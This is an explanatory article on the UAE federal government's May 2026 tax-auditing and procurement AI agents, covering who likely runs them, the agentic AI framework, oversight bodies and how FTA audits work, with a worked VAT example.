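# AI agents for tax auditing and procurement in the UAE federal government

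## The May 2026 launch and what was announced

On 20 May 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) government launched four AI agents, one each for tax auditing, procurement (the state's buying of goods and services), customer service and technical support. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, using data and other software, with limited supervision. The launch is part of a plan, announced that April, to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years.

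The launch took place at a national retreat at Qasr Al Watan, the presidential palace in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, who is also a vice president and rules the emirate of Dubai, led the retreat. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, vice president and chairman of the Presidential Court, and Sheikh Saif bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the interior minister, joined him. More than 400 ministers, federal leaders and media officials attended, according to the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. The agents were a small part of the day. Ministers presented the general framework, officials took part in workshops, and the head of ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, described the company's use of AI. Sheikh Mohammed's statement mentions the agents in half a sentence, alongside the graduation of a class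 from the federal AI training programme.

### The official wording

The official account describes each agent in one sentence. The Procurement AI Agent "supports procurement teams and streamlines sourcing procedures by optimising workflows", and aims to make operations faster and more efficient. Sourcing means finding and comparing suppliers. The Tax Auditing AI Agent is meant to "enhance data verification and tax review processes", with the stated gains of better compliance, shorter "audit turnaround times" and better "final outcomes". Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026), a second official copy, has the same wording. The other two are a customer happiness agent, which gives service staff quick access to information, and a technical support agent, which manages IT services and helps technicians resolve faults.

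The sentence about the tax agent gives little detail. "Data verification" could mean checking that a company has filled in every field of its tax return, or matching the return against thousands of invoices. The sentence would fit an agent that picks taxpayers for audit, one that checks figures after an auditor has opened a case, or one that drafts the findings. The procurement sentence is slightly more definite because it places the agent beside a team of people, while the tax sentence mentions no people, but that difference may only reflect a press officer's phrasing. The government also gave no figures for the gains. The National's news report on the launch said only that the tax agent's work "is expected to improve compliance and audit speed".

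The government did not say which authority operates either agent, who supplied them, which AI model they use or what data they can read. At launch, it published no test results or rules for how officials review the agents' output. It also did not specify the agents' powers, which may matter most to a taxpayer or a bidder. The government did not make clear whether the agents only read files and write notes for an auditor, or can also send out notices and remove suppliers from a shortlist.

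Later news does not establish who built the four agents that the government launched in May. In July 2026 Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government* (2026) reported that Inception42, a government-backed unit of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, planned to start deploying agentic AI across the federal government that quarter. Because that rollout was due to begin in July or later, it is not evidence that Inception42 built the earlier agents. ADNOC's chief executive told the retreat that the oil company runs more than 115 AI agents in functions that include procurement and auditing, but those are ADNOC's own systems and do not show that it supplied the government's.

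The official account calls the four "the nation's first cohort of AI Agents", which probably means the first batch under the new national programme. The federal government had already launched at least one system under the name "AI Agent". In September 2025 the Federal Authority for Government Human Resources (FAHR) introduced an assistant for staff matters, to serve more than 50,000 federal employees (FAHR, *UAE Government Launches HR AI Agent*, 2025). Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, also said in his opening speech at the retreat that his ministry was already running around 140 agentic assistants on a government platform called GovAI (Aletihad, *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government*, 2026).

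### Agents, chatbots and fixed rules

The UAE government uses the term "agentic AI" for AI that carries out work as well as answering questions. *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), on the government's public portal, describes a system that "can decide the steps needed and use available tools" to reach a goal. The ability to decide the steps separates an agent from older software.

Suppose a company claims a refund of value added tax (VAT). (This example is an illustration; the government has not described its tax agent in this detail.) A program with fixed rules might set aside every claim above a certain sum, applying the same prewritten rule each time. An auditor can ask a chatbot what the refund rules are, or paste in the claim and ask for an opinion, but the auditor still does the checking. An agent is given the goal of checking the claim and chooses each step based on what it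 found in the last one. It might open the return, notice one very large invoice, look up the supplier, find that the supplier's registration has lapsed, go back for earlier invoices from the same supplier and write up its findings. Choosing its own steps makes the agent useful on untidy cases, but it also makes its mistakes harder to foresee than those of a rule that anyone can read.

The National's *The UAE is on a journey* (2026), an editorial from the day of the launch, described the change as a move from "thinking" to "doing" and said that an agent, once trained for a job, can do it "with minimal supervision". Al Gergawi said using an agent was "like having an additional team member who executes the tasks you assign".

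Thomas Pramotedham, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi AI company Presight, told The National (2026) that government AI has an "operational layer" for high-volume, rule-based tasks such as processing documents. He placed agentic AI in more complex work, such as coordinating the flow of patients through hospitals. Checking tax data could fall into either category, so the name "Tax Auditing AI Agent" does not by itself establish how far the system chooses its own steps.

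The official Arabic term for "agentic AI" literally means "assisting AI". It appears in Aletihad's *حكومة الإمارات تعقد ورشة حول تطبيق الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026), a report on a June workshop that brought together more than 50 ministries and federal entities to put the plan into practice. Al Amir's *Sheikh Mohammed reviews UAE Agentic AI transformation plans at government retreat* accordingly has Sheikh Mohammed announcing "AI assistants", where the official English has "AI agents". Both terms refer to the same four systems. The Arabic may suggest a helper and the English a system that acts alone, but nothing the government has disclosed about how the systems work supports either reading.

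The tax auditing agent is software for government use and is different from a "tax agent", which in the UAE is a person licensed to represent taxpayers before the Federal Tax Authority (FTA). The FTA is the federal body that administers, collects and audits VAT, corporate tax and excise tax.

### Federal and emirate governments

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, of which Abu Dhabi and Dubai are the largest. Each emirate has its own ruler and government, with departments that do their own buying. The April plan and the four agents belong to the national government, whose ministries and authorities are called "federal entities".

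The federal and emirate levels are easy to confuse, partly because the same people serve at both. Sheikh Mohammed launched the agents as prime minister of the federation, but he also rules Dubai, and Dubai's media office published the English account of a federal event in Abu Dhabi. The emirates also have similar AI programmes of their own. In February 2026 Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with Inception, a G42 company, to bring AI into the emirate's back offices, starting with procurement and one other area. In October Dubai launched an accelerator for agentic AI, which is to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 of the emirate's entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). No announcement describes either programme as the source of the federal agents,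 and results from Abu Dhabi's procurement software would not be evidence of how well the federal procurement agent works.

### The April 2026 framework

The launch serves a plan that Sheikh Mohammed, the prime minister, announced 27 days earlier, at a Cabinet meeting on 23 April 2026. The plan is a framework to move half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The April language was bolder than anything in the May descriptions. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as saying that AI models can now "run an independent series of actions without human intervention" and that AI would become the government's "executive partner". The stated aims were lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services. Sheikh Mansour oversees the work, and Al Gergawi chairs the taskforce that drives it.

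Within a week, on 30 April, Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, the finance minister and chairman of the FTA's board, directed the authority to prepare for the plan, according to Emirates247's *Sheikh Maktoum directs FTA to prepare for UAE plan* (2026). Three weeks is a short time to build, test and install software that helps audit taxpayers. The agent may have grown out of a system that was already running, or the version launched on 20 May may have been an early one. The government has not said whether either is true. In his speech at the retreat, Al Gergawi divided the national programme into five tracks, but he did not mention auditing taxpayers in outlining them. One track covers the government's internal operations, with specialised teams for human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit. The procurement agent fits easily into that track, but internal audit is a check on the government's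 own books.

The government has not published a way of calculating "half" of its sectors, services and operations, which are different sorts of thing. The scope also differs between official statements. The April announcement lists all three, the prime minister's statement at the retreat mentions only services and operations, and the public portal lists all three again, with a deadline of 2028. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the finance company Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50 per cent is achievable if it counts services that AI assists, especially simple ones with many users. He thought that problems of trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. If assisted services are included, an agent that only fetches documents for a tax auditor could count towards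 the target.

Over the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt the change, how fast they implement the new standards, their understanding of the technology and their mastery of AI tools. None of these criteria concerns mistakes. The framework does provide for a phased rollout "based on continuous performance and impact assessment", which allows the government to slow down where a system performs badly. In his speech, Al Gergawi also announced a target of a 100 per cent improvement in the "accuracy and quality" of decisions, but he gave no baseline. Still, ministers now have a personal incentive to show adoption early, and the government has announced no comparable incentive for them to report that an agent has failed.

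At a second meeting, on 18 May, the Cabinet told each federal entity to form a team under its minister or head to carry out the transition of at least half of its services and operations. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, these teams will also set the targets and indicators for evaluating the change. Unless the central taskforce uses other measures, which the Cabinet's announcement does not mention, the people being assessed will help decide how they are assessed.

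An AI incident monitor hosted by the OECD lists the April plan as an "AI hazard", meaning that harm is plausible but none has occurred. The entry, *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI*, deserves little weight, because an AI system wrote the classification from news reports and the page carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

The 18 May meeting also approved training in agentic AI for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new joiners. The programme has separate strands for leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and trainers, and a digital platform will fit the lessons to each employee's role and level. Al Gergawi told the retreat that training would count towards promotions, appointments and performance evaluation. He said that the 80,000 would have the productive capacity of 800,000, but his only support for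 this tenfold gain was a reference to global studies that found rises of more than 40 per cent in some sectors.

By late November the government had signed up nine technology companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Presight and Inception42, to help with the training, according to Ata's *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*. In the same month it presented 17 partners for FedAI, a shared federal platform where government entities will build and run agents, according to CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026). The training announcements describe courses, labs and workshops at several levels, but do not mention a course for tax auditors or procurement officers on how to check the output of the two agents launched in May.

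## Which authorities are responsible for the two agents

The official launch text of 20 May does not name an operating authority for either agent. Dubai Media Office's account credits the launch only to "the UAE Government". The obvious candidates are the FTA for tax and the Ministry of Finance (MoF) for procurement, but neither appears to have claimed responsibility for an agent since. FTA auditors are very probably the users of the tax agent, because auditing federal taxes is the FTA's job. The case for the MoF is weaker, and a meeting the ministry held in September 2026 counts against it.

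The authority that uses an agent may not be the one that runs it. FTA auditors, for example, could be using software that a private company built and a ministry hosts. The government has not disclosed who built or hosts the software.

### Statements since May

The FTA has talked about AI several times since the launch. On 11 June its director-general, Abdulaziz Al Mulla, wrote in the newspaper Emarat Al Youm that AI and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed office tasks) had helped review more than 66,000 applications to register for corporate tax in 2025. Registration comes before any audit, so that figure is not evidence about the May agent. On 16 November Emarat Al Youm published the authority's announcement that it had won a gold-level certificate for institutional readiness and agility, which covers standards for AI transformation. The report quotes two senior FTA officials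 and does not mention an auditing agent. On 25 November Aletihad reported that the FTA had held a hackathon on agentic AI in taxation, aimed at making services more efficient and proactive.

Tax authorities have good reasons to keep quiet about how they audit, so the FTA's silence is only weak evidence that it has no agent. The MoF's record is stronger evidence that the ministry has none. In September it held a "customers' council" in Dubai, a meeting with partner organisations and users of its services, as part of a government programme to cut bureaucracy. Al Bayan's *وزارة المالية توظّف الذكاء الاصطناعي لتطوير 6 مجالات* (2026) describes sessions that explored agentic AI in six areas of the ministry's work, including government procurement, budgeting, payroll and the closing of the annual accounts. For each area, participants discussed which tasks the AI could support, what data it would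 need and what controls the ministry should have in place before moving from testing to adoption.

So four months after the launch, the ministry was still treating agentic AI in procurement as something to explore. If it already ran the government's procurement agent, it would have had an obvious example to show the meeting, but Al Bayan's report does not mention one. The ministry does publicise AI that it runs. For example, *Ministry of Finance integrates generative AI into Call Centre* reports that the centre resolved about 97 per cent of queries at first contact in the first half of 2026. The ministry could still be responsible for the procurement agent, since the September sessions may have looked for uses beyond those of an existing agent. But this evidence makes the attribution less certain than the ministry's role in procurement would suggest.

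### The case for the FTA

The best evidence that the FTA uses the tax agent is the agent's name. The shorter audits promised in the launch text also suggest this. The agent needs access to the tax data it verifies, and much of that data is in EmaraTax, the FTA's online platform for registration, returns, payments and refunds. According to Al Mulla, EmaraTax exchanges data with more than 30 government and private bodies. Even if another ministry hosts the agent, it would be hard to make it work without the FTA's cooperation.

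The FTA board meeting of 30 April gives this case only limited support. Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed told the FTA to prepare for agentic AI, and spoke of a transition to "the era of autonomous systems" and of AI that makes "highly accurate decisions with unprecedented speed" across financial management. He said staff would concentrate on planning, oversight and innovation. However, maktoum.ae's account of the meeting, *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026), does not mention an auditing agent. The instruction was also not specific to the FTA, because less than three weeks later the Cabinet told every federal entity to set up a team for the same purpose.

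The same account does show why the FTA might want help with audits. The authority had 743,000 registrants for corporate tax and 587,000 for VAT, and many businesses were presumably registered for both. It was also using AI before April. In October 2025 it launched FTAGPT, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about tax law, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's FTA launches AI tools to simplify tax filing, support taxpayers* (2025). The FTA therefore had AI projects under way that could have produced an agent by May, but whether one did is unknown.

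### The case for the Ministry of Finance

The MoF's claim to responsibility for the procurement agent is based on its Digital Procurement Platform, through which federal entities buy from registered suppliers. According to the ministry's page *Digital Procurement Platform*, the system dates from 2021 and connects all federal entities with those suppliers. It covers the whole procurement cycle, including announcing tenders, receiving bids, awarding contracts and rating suppliers' performance. An agent that helps to find and compare suppliers would have more data to draw on there than anywhere else in the federal government.

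The MoF runs the platform, but other federal bodies also buy through it. The launch text doesn't specify whose "procurement teams" the agent supports. The MoF could have attached the agent to the platform for every federal buyer to use, or a single ministry could have installed it for its own staff. Al Gergawi's Ministry of Cabinet Affairs is another candidate because it was already running its own agentic assistants in May. The MoF is still the most likely candidate, though only slightly.

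If both inferences are right, the two agents fall under Sheikh Maktoum, who is both minister of finance and chairman of the FTA. One politician would then be accountable for the software that helps to check taxpayers and the software that helps to choose suppliers. His holding both posts does not strengthen either inference, because the FTA has its own board and director-general, and a shared political head is little evidence of who operates a given system. The ministry and the FTA do work together on some technology, including a national electronic invoicing project.

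### Who supervises the programme

The supervising bodies are much better documented than the operators. Under the prime minister and the Cabinet, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed supervises Al Gergawi's taskforce. Aletihad's report of the May retreat calls Al Gergawi chairman of the "Agentic AI Project Executive Committee", which is probably a more formal name for the same taskforce. His Ministry of Cabinet Affairs organises much of the practical work, such as the June workshop for federal entities. These people are responsible for meeting the programme's two-year target, but the published descriptions of their roles do not establish who would have to correct a faulty tax audit or a badly run tender.

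On 14 June, after the launch, the prime minister announced the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which will have more direct control over standards. Ata's *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (2026) covers the announcement in English. The authority reports to the Cabinet under Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI. According to Al Bayan, it takes in Al Olama's ministerial office, the UAE Data Office and the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator. It will write standards and working guides for AI and data management and ensure that federal entities follow them. It will also manage how those entities share data, which could matter a good deal to a tax agent that draws on records from outside the FTA.

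The government created the authority 25 days after launching the agents, so the authority cannot have cleared them beforehand, although the offices it absorbed may have played some part. The announcement does not specify whether the authority will review systems already in use. The authority leads the national AI strategy and is supposed to raise AI's contribution to the economy, but it also polices how federal entities use the technology. Its stake in adoption may make it slower to stop a government system that performs badly, and the announcement does not describe an outside check on the authority.

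### The 90-day order

In June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs gathered more than 300 officials from 50 federal entities in Dubai and gave each entity 90 days to produce its own agentic AI service or operation. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities*, each entity first chooses a service or operation, then designs how it should work, and finally defines the technical requirements and drafts initial plans to carry it out.

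It is not quite clear how much each entity had to finish within 90 days. The article refers to a full launch in that time, but also to a requirement that each entity "begin implementing" its choice, and the last of the three steps produces requirements and plans. An entity could apparently have completed all three steps without a working agent, so the order does not establish that 50 new agents were running by the autumn.

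The workshop identified ten priority areas, including internal audit and procurement and contracts, but not taxpayer auditing. Entities were to favour operations with many transactions, frequent use, clearly documented procedures and up-to-date data. Routine purchasing fits that description well, so at least one entity has probably picked it. Several federal procurement agents may now exist or be in development, so a later report of one in use at a ministry might not be about the agent from May.

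The May agent may have served only one entity or handled only a few sourcing tasks. If it already served buyers across the whole federal government, there would be less reason to ask individual entities to develop their own. This is conjecture, because the planners may have put every common back-office function on the list without considering what already existed.

As part of the same programme, officials began a survey of operations across all ministries and federal entities to take stock of AI applications in use or in development. The survey probably contains some of the missing information, since a complete one would include the four May agents and the bodies that run them, but the government does not appear to have published it.

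### The September review and FedAI

By early September the government was describing the programme's first phase as finished. On 9 September TAG 91.1's *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project* reported on a session of the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. In the first phase, officials had trained staff, assessed government services and operations, and set priorities. The second phase was to include the use of agentic AI. This is odd because the government had already launched four agents in May, though those agents may have been pilots or the summary may have been loosely worded. The report does not mention the four agents or give the number of services that came out of the 90-day order.

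The council also reviewed FedAI, the shared federal platform for agents. The Cabinet approved it in late November, and two days later Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, crown prince of Dubai and federal defence minister, announced its first 17 partners. FedAI gives entities access to the partners' AI models and tools and lets them share what they build, which should reduce costs and speed up new projects, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026).

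The Cabinet approved FedAI six months after the tax and procurement agents launched in May, so the agents must have started elsewhere. They could move onto the platform later, since the November strategy aims to put most agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. But Gokulan's report does not connect FedAI or its 17 partners with the agents, and no public statement names a supplier for either one, so being a FedAI partner is not evidence that a company built them.

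A shared platform could also make responsibility harder to trace. Suppose one ministry builds a procurement agent on FedAI with a partner's model, and a second ministry adopts the agent. If it overlooks a qualified supplier, the fault might lie in the model, the first ministry's design or the second ministry's setup. The published accounts of FedAI do not specify who would be responsible for the error.

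### Similar systems in Abu Dhabi and at ADNOC

The federal procurement agent is most easily confused with (In)Procurement, which the emirate of Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement is working on with Inception. The department has described this product in far more detail than the federal government has given about its own agent. The software is meant to automate supplier registration from end to end and provide "virtual purchasing assistants" for repetitive orders. It also includes tools that help staff negotiate and write requests for proposals, the documents that invite suppliers to bid. The department expects about 25 uses of AI in procurement alone.

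The Abu Dhabi software is separate from the federal agent, although the two are described in similar terms. The Abu Dhabi software aims to "streamline sourcing", and the federal agent "streamlines sourcing procedures". The phrase is common in procurement, and the department's announcement concerns the emirate's own government, so the Abu Dhabi software's features are not evidence of what the federal agent does.

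ADNOC's agents are easy to confuse with the federal government's for a different reason, because the company presented them at the same retreat and the same official account covers them. Sultan Al Jaber, ADNOC's chief executive and the federal minister of industry, said that besides the company's corporate agents, employees use 3,000 AI models in their daily tasks, and that use of agentic AI at the company had reached 80 per cent over the previous 90 days. These figures describe the oil company's internal administration, not federal officials' use of the four government agents, for which the government has released no figures.

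## What the tax auditing agent does

The launch text gives the tax auditing agent two functions, "data verification" and "tax review", and the government has published nothing more specific since. These functions best fit the middle of the audit procedure that UAE law sets out for the FTA, where an auditor compares a tax return with the company's own records. This is an inference from the law and a one-sentence description, and the agent may do less or something different.

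### The stages of an audit

The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Federal Decree-Law No. 28 of 2022* (2022), an English text of the Tax Procedures Law, contains the main rules, and the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Decision No. (74) of 2023* (2023) adds the detail. Both apply to VAT, corporate tax and excise tax. Amendments to the law took effect on 1 January 2026, but they barely change the audit itself. PwC's *Significant legislative updates to tax procedures, VAT, and excise tax laws* (2025) lists changes to refunds, credit balances, corrections, time limits and the FTA's power to issue binding guidance, but none to the articles on conducting an audit and issuing an assessment.

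Those articles do not mention AI. They define a tax auditor as "any employee of the Authority appointed to conduct a Tax Audit", so legally the agent can only be a tool that an auditor uses. The last column of the table below is inference, because the government has not disclosed which stage of an audit the agent works on.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Could the announced functions cover it? |
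|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Returns, past compliance, data from other bodies | A decision to audit | Partly |
| Notice | The decision to audit | A formal notice to the taxpayer | No |
| Records | The FTA's request | Accounts, invoices, contracts | Partly |
| Checking | The return and the records | A list of discrepancies | Yes, both functions |
| Findings | Discrepancies and the taxpayer's explanations | The audit results | Probably, as a draft |
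| Assessment | The audit results | A formal decision on the tax due | Only the preparation |
| Penalties | The unpaid tax and the dates | A second formal decision | Only the arithmetic |

Before it opens an audit, the FTA has to consider the taxpayer's duty to comply, the tax it expects to collect, the work the audit would cause both sides and whether the audit is necessary to protect the tax system. In practice it looks for signs of risk, according to *From VAT to Corporate Tax* (2025), a guide by the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal, although it can still pick companies at random. The firm gives the example of a company that reports 120 million UAE dirhams (AED 120m) of taxable sales for VAT but only AED 100m of revenue for corporate tax. The gap may be innocent, since selling old equipment counts as a taxable sale for VAT but not normally as revenue.

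Software can look for such gaps in every pair of returns the FTA holds, and "data verification" could mean this. But according to the launch text, the agent will shorten audits, which choosing whom to audit would not do by itself. If the agent does help with selection, its mistakes in choosing taxpayers would be hard to correct, because a taxpayer cannot object to the FTA's decision to audit.

The FTA must normally give at least ten business days' notice of an audit. In some cases, such as when it has serious grounds to suspect evasion, auditors can arrive unannounced and close the premises for up to 72 hours, with written consent from the director-general or a deputy. Software could fill in the notice, but neither announced function includes sending it. A company that corrects its own error before the notice arrives pays a much lower penalty.

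Auditors can then inspect premises, electronic records and accounting systems, take original documents and require other people to hand over information about the taxpayer. Businesses generally have to keep their accounts, invoices and contracts for five years. Since April 2026, the FTA has also had an explicit power to extend the time it holds seized documents, according to PwC's *Amendments to the Executive Regulations of the Tax Procedures Law* (2026). An agent could do data verification by checking the delivered files for gaps, such as a missing month of sales or a break in the invoice numbers, but it could not count the stock in a warehouse. The FTA made 93,000 inspection visits in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before, according to Alvarez & Marsal.

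Both functions fit the next stage, in which the auditor compares the return with the records and asks the company about differences, sometimes over several rounds. Much of this work is matching figures across many documents, which is slow by hand. An agent could most plausibly improve "audit turnaround times" at this stage. Software cannot shorten the ten days' notice, and the FTA already has to report the results within ten business days of finishing. The time in between has only outer limits. The FTA generally has five years from the end of a tax period to audit it, according to ATOZ's *UAE tax procedures updates* (2025). If it gives notice within those five years, it has four years from the notice to finish. In cases of evasion or failure to register, the limit is 15 years.

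An agent that had compiled the discrepancies could also draft the findings, which may be what "tax review" means. After receiving the audit results, the taxpayer has 20 business days to request the documents and data behind the tax calculation. The FTA can withhold material that would reveal its internal correspondence or decisions, and the 2023 regulation does not specify whether this exception covers an AI agent's working notes.

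"Review" also has a narrower legal meaning, the process in which a taxpayer asks the FTA to reconsider an assessment it has issued. An agent that handled those requests would start work only after the audit. This reading is possible but less likely, because the launch text refers to audit times.

A tax assessment is the FTA's formal decision on how much tax a company owes. The FTA must issue one when, for example, a return is wrong or a registered company has not filed or paid. The assessment must give the adjustments, the net tax and the reasons. A fixed rule can spot a missing return without AI. A harder case is when the records do not allow an exact figure. The FTA can then estimate the tax, and it must amend the estimate when relevant new information appears. An agent could prepare the calculation in either case, but issuing the assessment goes beyond both "verification" and "review".

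Penalties come in a separate assessment. Since 14 April 2026, a company whose undisclosed error is found by auditors pays 15 per cent of the unpaid tax plus 1 per cent for each month, according to Alvarez & Marsal. A company that discloses the error before the audit notice pays only the 1 per cent a month. Software can easily calculate these penalties, though the launch text does not mention them. Evasion is harder for software to assess because it depends on intent. The FTA has to prove evasion, which can lead to prison, whereas in an ordinary dispute the taxpayer has to prove that the return is accurate.

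### The data the FTA holds

The government has not disclosed what data the agent can read, so it is unclear how much of this work the agent can do. The FTA has what taxpayers file in EmaraTax, and it also receives data through the platform's links to more than 30 public and private bodies. Al Mulla wrote in June that these links work instantly and spare taxpayers from submitting the same documents repeatedly.

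Some of the data comes from government bodies that license businesses. By law, they must notify the FTA within 20 business days of issuing or renewing a licence, and give the company's address, activities, owners, partners and directors. An auditor could use this to find a business that should have registered for tax, or to see that a trader and its main supplier have the same owner.

Other links support only one service and would be of little use in an audit. Gulf News' *Smart kiosks, digital invoices cut processing times in UAE's evolving tax ecosystem* describes a connection to the central bank that reduces the bank details citizens must enter when reclaiming VAT on a new home. The figure of 30 bodies is therefore a poor guide to how much the FTA can learn about an ordinary trader.

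Since April 2026, the FTA has needed an agreement with another government body before passing it taxpayer data. The agreement must protect confidentiality and define the permitted use. The 2023 regulation already required a memorandum on use, security and access, so the change is smaller than *UAE Refines Tax Procedures Framework Through Targeted Amendments* (Variyam, 2026) suggests when it describes a move away from broad discretion. If another ministry hosts the tax agent, such an agreement would probably have to cover it.

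The biggest gap is in transaction-level data. A VAT return gives totals for a period, not a list of every sale. To check those totals against invoices, an agent needs either the company's own records, which the FTA usually gets only after opening an audit, or a separate source of invoice data, which the UAE is now building.

### Electronic invoicing

Under the new system, businesses issue invoices and credit notes as structured data that software can read directly. (A credit note cancels or reduces an earlier invoice, such as when a customer returns goods.) Businesses exchange these documents through accredited service providers, and the data also goes to the Federal Tax Authority (FTA). The Ministry of Finance regulates the system and the FTA runs it. The ministry's *Ministry of Finance organises eInvoicing Programme Awareness event* (2026) promises "near real-time visibility" of transactions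 and, later, pre-filled tax returns.

A trial of e-invoicing began in mid-2026 (Gokulan, *UAE begins e-invoicing trial as companies prepare for major digital shift*). The system becomes compulsory in two steps, on 1 January and 1 July 2027 (Patel, 2026, *UAE E-Invoicing 2027*). Larger businesses go first. Those with annual revenue of AED 50m or more had until 30 October 2026 to appoint a service provider, and delay can bring fines of AED 5,000 a month (Varghese, *UAE e-invoicing deadline*).

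At first, the system will not capture transactions between members of the same tax group, which is a set of related companies that the FTA treats as one taxpayer. In October 2026 the MoF excluded these transactions for two years (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE amends e-invoicing regulations as implementation deadline draws closer*). The same amendment removed the requirement for businesses to store their invoice data inside the UAE.

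The government launched the tax agent in May 2026, before the electronic invoicing trial started, so the agent cannot have depended on electronic invoices at launch. It may use them later, which would make its "data verification" much more extensive. But the benefit would come slowly, because auditors can generally go back five years. An audit in 2030 could still cover a period in 2026 for which most of the invoices are in the company's own files.

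### The FTA's earlier AI systems

The FTA's interest in AI predates the national programme. In July 2024 it was studying whether to use AI to manage the tax system, according to Lexis' *AI Use in Tax Management Being Considered* (2024), a summary of a local press report. By October 2025 it had two chatbots, neither of which checks a company's figures. FTAGPT, the staff assistant, is meant especially for call centre employees and others who deal directly with taxpayers. TARA, on the FTA's website, answers taxpayers' questions about the law and can tell them the status of an application in EmaraTax.

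A third system is a little closer to audit work. According to Khaleej Times, the FTA analyses common mistakes in registration, filing and payment, and sends messages to help taxpayers avoid them and the fines that can follow.

The authority also uses software to examine what taxpayers submit, including more than 66,000 corporate tax registrations in 2025. Al Mulla gave a combined total for AI and robotic process automation, so it is unclear how much of the work needed AI. He also wrote that these tools make automated decisions under clear criteria. The FTA is therefore willing to let software make some decisions, but checking a registration application is much easier than deciding whether a company has declared all its sales.

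The system most similar to the announced agent is probably the one that checks VAT refunds for Emiratis who build new homes. It verifies the amount claimed and the suppliers' tax registration numbers. The scheme had refunded about AED 3.72 billion by the end of March 2026, according to Gulf News, but each claim concerns one building and a limited set of invoices. In an audit, the difficulty is often that the relevant invoice is missing from the file.

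In the same June account, the FTA lists risk assessment and data analysis among its uses of AI. It first looks for possible uses, partly in workshops with its business units, and then assesses whether the data is ready. It takes the chosen uses from proof of concept to full operation in phases. The May agent could be at any of these stages.

The FTA's workload is also growing. In February 2026 it had about 710,000 registrants for corporate tax and 573,000 for VAT, according to Dubai Media Office. By the end of April it had 743,000 and 587,000. If every VAT registrant files quarterly, the FTA receives more than 2.3 million VAT returns a year. It made 93,000 inspection visits in 2024, about one for every six VAT registrants in April 2026. A visit can be much less thorough than a full audit, so auditors probably never look closely at most returns.

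Software could give every return at least a first check, but if it flagged just 1 per cent of the VAT returns, officials would have more than 23,000 cases a year to review.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a trader files a quarterly VAT return declaring sales of AED 10.0m before tax, all at the standard rate of 5 per cent. The trader's invoices for the quarter add up to AED 10.6m.

| | Sales (AED) | VAT at 5% (AED) |
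|---|---|---|
| Total of the invoices | 10,600,000 | 530,000 |
| Declared in the return | 10,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Apparent shortfall | 600,000 | 30,000 |
| Explained by credit notes | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Still unexplained | 200,000 | 10,000 |

In the first comparison, the trader appears to have underpaid by AED 30,000. But customers returned some goods, and the trader issued credit notes for AED 0.4m. These account for AED 20,000 of the missing tax and leave AED 10,000 unexplained. An agent that could read the invoices but not the credit notes would report a shortfall three times the correct amount, even if its arithmetic were right.

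At present, the FTA would usually not notice this difference from the return alone, which shows only the AED 10.0m. Sales at this rate come to about AED 40m a year, below the AED 50m threshold, so the trader would probably not have to join the electronic invoicing system until July 2027. Until then, the agent could make the comparison only after auditors had asked for the invoices. Once the trader joins, the agent could make it before anyone opens an audit, and the credit notes should arrive with the invoices.

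Matching is the easy part of the work for software, which can add up the invoices, look for duplicates, link each credit note to the invoice it corrects and recalculate the tax. It can also check whether the dates fall in the right quarter and whether each customer's tax number is valid. Fixed rules are enough for most of this. An AI agent would be more useful where the records are untidy, for example if a credit note describes the returned goods but leaves out the invoice number.

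The last AED 200,000 is harder to explain. The trader may have left a sale out of the return. But one of the invoices may be for an export, on which the VAT rate can be zero, or for an order that the customer cancelled before delivery. An agent could search for a shipping document or read the emails about the order, and a good one might well find the right explanation. Someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. For instance, if the weights on the shipping document and the invoice differ, the cause might be a typing error or a false export claim.

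The credit notes can need judgement too. Suppose the trader issued most of them in the last two days of the quarter to a company with the same owner. The numbers would match, but an auditor might doubt that any goods came back and ask to see the warehouse records. With the licensing data, an agent could flag the common owner and the dates, but neither would prove that the goods never came back.

A rule that took effect in January 2026 calls for even more judgement. A business can normally deduct the VAT it has paid to its suppliers, but the FTA can now refuse the deduction if the business should have known that a purchase was connected to tax evasion, according to ATOZ. Software can establish that a supplier's registration had lapsed, but whether the business should have known about the evasion depends partly on what checks it made before claiming the deduction, and the answer may not be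 in any database.

The size of the remaining error also determines how the business can correct it. A business that finds it has underpaid by more than AED 10,000 must send the FTA a formal disclosure within 20 business days. If it has underpaid by AED 10,000 or less, it can normally correct the mistake in a later return. The trader in this example has underpaid by exactly AED 10,000, so overlooking one more AED 100 invoice, which carries AED 5 of tax, would mean it had to make a formal disclosure.

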